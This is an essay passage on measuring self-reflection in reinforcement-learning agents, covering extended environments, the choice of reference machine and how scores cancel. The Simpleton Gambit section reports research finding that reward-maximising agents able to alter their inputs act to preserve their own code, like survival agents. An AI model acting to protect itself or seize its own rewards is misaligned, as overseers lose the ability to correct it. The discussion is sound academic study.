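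### What a high score would show

An agent can get a perfect score in the zeroed-reward environment without any model of itself, so the argument that such rewards teach an agent to reason about itself has to rest on the variety of environments in the average. In one environment, rewards depend on what the agent would do if it saw a button, and in another, on what it would do if its rewards had been zero. A third environment in the library is a prediction game in which the agent's own policy determines the opponent's moves. An agent that could answer any question about its own behaviour could use that ability in all of them. Alexander and colleagues add that some of the questions would concern impossible histories, such as what the agent would do just after taking an action it would never take.

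This argument is informal, and there is no theorem that an agent with a high score must examine itself. By definition, the measure cannot detect self-examination directly. If one program works out its actions by simulating itself and another reads the same actions from a list, they have the same policy. Every environment in the sum must then respond to them in the same way, so they get the same score.

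The score also reflects ordinary competence. An extended environment can ignore the agent's policy, so the sum includes every well-behaved ordinary environment, and an agent could get much of its score from these. We can cancel out this part by comparing two traditionally equivalent agents, which earn the same rewards in every ordinary environment. Any difference between their scores must come from environments that depend on what they would do in impossible histories. But the difference could still be due to behaviour that happens to be easy to predict, as with an agent that freezes in those histories.

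A high average also doesn't guarantee a good result in any particular environment. Alexander makes this point about performance measures in general in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, and compares it to an election, where a candidate can get a high percentage of the votes without getting yours. In some environments, no amount of self-knowledge would help. Alexander describes one that shows the agent an instruction to act differently from the agent with source code k, where k is the agent's own code. The agent can't comply, because whatever it does is what the agent with code k does.

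Alexander argues informally that an agent can't know both its own source code and that this code always produces an action. If it knew both, it could safely run the code, see what it was about to do, and do something else, which is a contradiction. If the argument is right, a self-reflective agent can have only a partial model of itself, though that may be enough to predict what it would do at a button.

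An average over a small set of environments may not favour self-reflection, since the simple agent scored highest in the 2021 test.

### How the score depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The formal definition sets the language by choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. An environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million, though it would hardly matter when compressing a long file.

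In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much the choice of reference machine matters for Legg and Hutter's measure, using rewards between 0 and 1. AIXI is an idealized agent defined to get the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter score it on a different machine, which gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment. There, AIXI's usual first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI therefore scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

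They also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine under which that policy scores as close to the maximum as we like. They do this by giving a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and gives 0 reward forever once the agent deviates.

We can do something similar for the self-reflection measure by building a new reference machine from any existing one. On the new machine, the one-bit program 0 produces the zeroed-reward environment with discounting, and every other program is a program for the old machine with ten 1s in front. The zeroed-reward environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/1,024. A constant agent, which models nothing, therefore scores at least 0.499 on the new machine, where no agent can score more than 0.501.

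It is hard to say what a natural machine would be, which weakens the obvious objection that the new machine is contrived. Leike and Hutter discuss how Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate each other, which failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist. They also consider accepting only machines that have short translators to and from some reference machine. That rule would not obviously exclude the new machine, which needs only ten extra bits to run an old program. A translator in the other direction needs little more than the code for the zeroed-reward environment, which takes ten lines of Python. Leike and Hutter point out that the rule also leaves open which reference machine to use.

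Alexander and colleagues accept that their conjecture about the reality check has this weakness, and note that one could contrive a machine for either result. The claim that a good average requires self-reflection depends on the machine in the same way, so it can't be true for every choice of weights, and at best is true for reasonable ones.

### Why ignoring rewards scores zero

Alexander and Hutter propose one condition that a reasonable machine should meet. For every environment μ they define a dual, or negative, environment. Whenever μ would give a reward of r, its negative gives −r. (When the negative looks back at the agent's past rewards, it reverses their signs too, so that it can tell what μ would have done.) The condition is that an environment and its negative always have the same complexity:

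K(μ) = K(negative of μ)

Many machines meet this condition. Alexander and Hutter show how to turn any machine into one that does, by starting each program with a keyword, POS or NEG. The program runs as usual after POS, while after NEG the machine reverses the signs of the rewards. The two versions of a program are equally long, so they have equal weight.

On any such machine, every agent that ignores rewards has a Legg–Hutter intelligence of exactly zero. The proof pairs each environment with its negative:

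1. If an agent earns a total of V in μ, its dual (which responds to each reward as the agent would to its opposite) goes through a mirror image of the same run in the negative of μ, takes the same actions, and earns −V.
2. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, because changing signs makes no difference to it. So if it earns V in μ, it earns −V in the negative of μ.
3. The two environments have the same weight, so these two totals cancel. For example, if both have a complexity of 12 and the agent earns 0.6 in one, they contribute 0.6/4,096 and −0.6/4,096.
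4. The whole sum consists of such pairs, apart from environments that are their own negatives, in which the agent earns 0. The total is therefore 0.

Alexander and Hutter describe this as blind luck in one environment becoming blind misfortune in another. The proof uses only the fact that the agent is its own dual, so agents like the reactive agent, which responds to the size of a reward but not its sign, also score zero. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that an agent ignores its rewards.

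Their theorem covers ordinary environments, but the same pairing works for extended ones if the negative environment simulates the agent's dual wherever the original would simulate the agent. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so if an extended environment and its negative always have equal complexity, such an agent also has a universal self-reflection intelligence of zero.

This is consistent with its perfect score in the zeroed-reward environment, because that environment has a negative too. It is the opposite environment from the 2021 test, where matching the copy earns −1. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, two simple agents would earn:

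| Agent | Zeroed-reward environment | Its negative | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does a | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Does a until it receives −1, then always does b | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the negative environment, the agent that switches loses 1/2 on its first action. From then on it does b, but it would have done a if its rewards had been zero, so it earns +1 every time and makes up the loss. No deterministic agent can do better on this pair, because every deterministic agent matches its copy on the first action.

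To get a good average, an agent must therefore respond to rewards somewhere. To get full marks in the zeroed-reward environment, it must act there as it would have without them. The agent that switches does both without a model of itself. It responds only to a reward of −1, which it never receives in the zeroed-reward environment.

The symmetry condition also doesn't solve the problem of choosing a machine. If we add the POS and NEG keywords to the contrived machine above, the constant agent's score drops from about 0.5 to 0. But with this change, the agent that switches scores at least 0.249, and no agent can score more than 0.251.

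### The Simpleton Gambit

The zeroed-reward environment rewards an agent for particular actions, which a simple agent may happen to choose. An environment that can read the agent's code could instead reward it for becoming simple. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment of this kind. The agent is offered more reward than it could get in any other way, but to get it, the agent must permanently limit itself to one default action. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, consider how different kinds of self-modifying agent would respond.

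An agent that maximizes its reward accepts the offer, because no other choice would earn as much. An agent that maximizes something else also accepts if the offer is in terms of what it values. A goal-seeking agent, for example, would accept if becoming a simpleton were the best way to reach its goal. An agent that cares only about gaining knowledge would have no reason to accept mere reward.

The danger, as noted on LessWrong, is that the agent may be wrong about the offer. Suppose it could earn 1,000 by carrying on as usual, or 5,000 by becoming a simpleton, after which it would earn nothing more. If it assigns probability p to the offer being genuine, accepting is worth 5,000p, so it should accept when p is above 20%. At p = 30%, accepting is worth 1,500 on average, but 70% of the time the agent ends up with nothing and can't go back.

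*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, cites Orseau and Ring's paper among work showing that an agent can avoid harming itself if it modifies itself directly and can predict the effect. Accepting the gambit is consistent with this, since a genuine offer does the agent no harm by its own standard. *AI Safety Gridworlds* adds that researchers have mostly not studied agents that modify themselves through actions in their environment without knowing at first what those actions will do.

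A reward-maximizing agent doesn't always give up its code so readily. In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study agents that can alter their own inputs, in environments that can read and rewrite the agents' code. They find that under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, meaning to keep its code intact. A likely reason is that an agent that controls its inputs can give itself the maximum reward at every step, so the main threat to its reward is a change to the code that does this.

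The gambit also rewards a change that the zeroed-reward rule may punish. Accepting the gambit is the agent's last response to reward, and the environment rewards it for no longer responding. If an agent in the zeroed-reward environment turned itself into a simpleton because its past rewards had convinced it that this would earn more, it would get −1 whenever its default action differed from what its unchanged self would have done. The same happens to the agent that stopped alternating after ten good rewards. The two environments treat the change differently because the zeroed-reward rule compares the agent's action with what it would have done without the rewards that changed it, whereas the gambit depends on what the agent is now.

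### Telling three outcomes apart

An agent may earn +1 at every step in the zeroed-reward environment for one of three reasons. It may never have responded to reward, like the constant agent. It may have learned from its rewards to act as it would have without them, like the Q-learner, which usually loses a point or two first. Or it may use a model of its own policy to work out what it would do on the altered history.

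A self-modelling agent can even have the same policy as an agent that ignores rewards. Suppose a program chooses each action by simulating itself on its history with the rewards set to zero. It needs a separate rule for histories whose rewards are already zero, because otherwise each simulation would start another identical one and the program would never act. Its action then depends only on the zeroed history, so its policy ignores rewards even though the program simulates itself. No reward in any extended environment can distinguish it from a program that applies the same rule directly to the zeroed history.

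The tests therefore have to measure more than the total reward, and one of them has to examine more than the policy. A simple first test is to put the trained agent in an ordinary environment that rewards a different action. If the agent was doing a, the new environment would give +1 for b and −1 for a. An agent that never responded to reward would keep doing a, while the Q-learner would switch to b, which shows that it was responding to its rewards all along.

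Testing for a self-model is harder. The closest test is SelfRecognition, an environment in the library of Alexander and colleagues. It shows the agent true-or-false statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and rewards it for judging them correctly. If the agent had to name its action instead, an agent that always takes action a would answer "a" and be right every time. With true-or-false statements, half of them false, the same agent is right only half the time.

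But an agent could also learn the answers by trial and error if it saw the same statements repeatedly. A better test would count only the agent's first answer to each new statement, after it had learned the format from others. Even then, the agent might do well by generalizing from earlier answers, for instance if it had learned that statements about action 1 are usually true.

A tester could help rule out memorization by changing the agent's policy for one situation, leaving everything else alone, and asking about that situation before giving the agent any further reward. An agent that consults its own policy would change its answer at once, while one that had memorized the old answer would repeat it. SelfRefl(A), the modified agent from the pseudo-visibility game, would pass this test because it works out its label afresh for every scene.

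| Test | Never responded to reward | Learned from reward | Models its own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward a different action in an ordinary environment | Keeps its old action | Changes its action | May do either |
| Ask about its behaviour in a new situation | Right about half the time | Right about half the time, unless it can generalize | Usually right |
| Change its policy in one situation, then ask about it | Gives the same answer | Gives the old answer until it gets new rewards | Changes its answer at once |

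The published experiments on extended environments don't include tests of this kind. Alexander and colleagues report average rewards, which can show that an agent did well but not which of the three explanations is correct. Their results for the tempting button suggest that the standard agents weren't modelling their own policies, since all four pushed most of the buttons.
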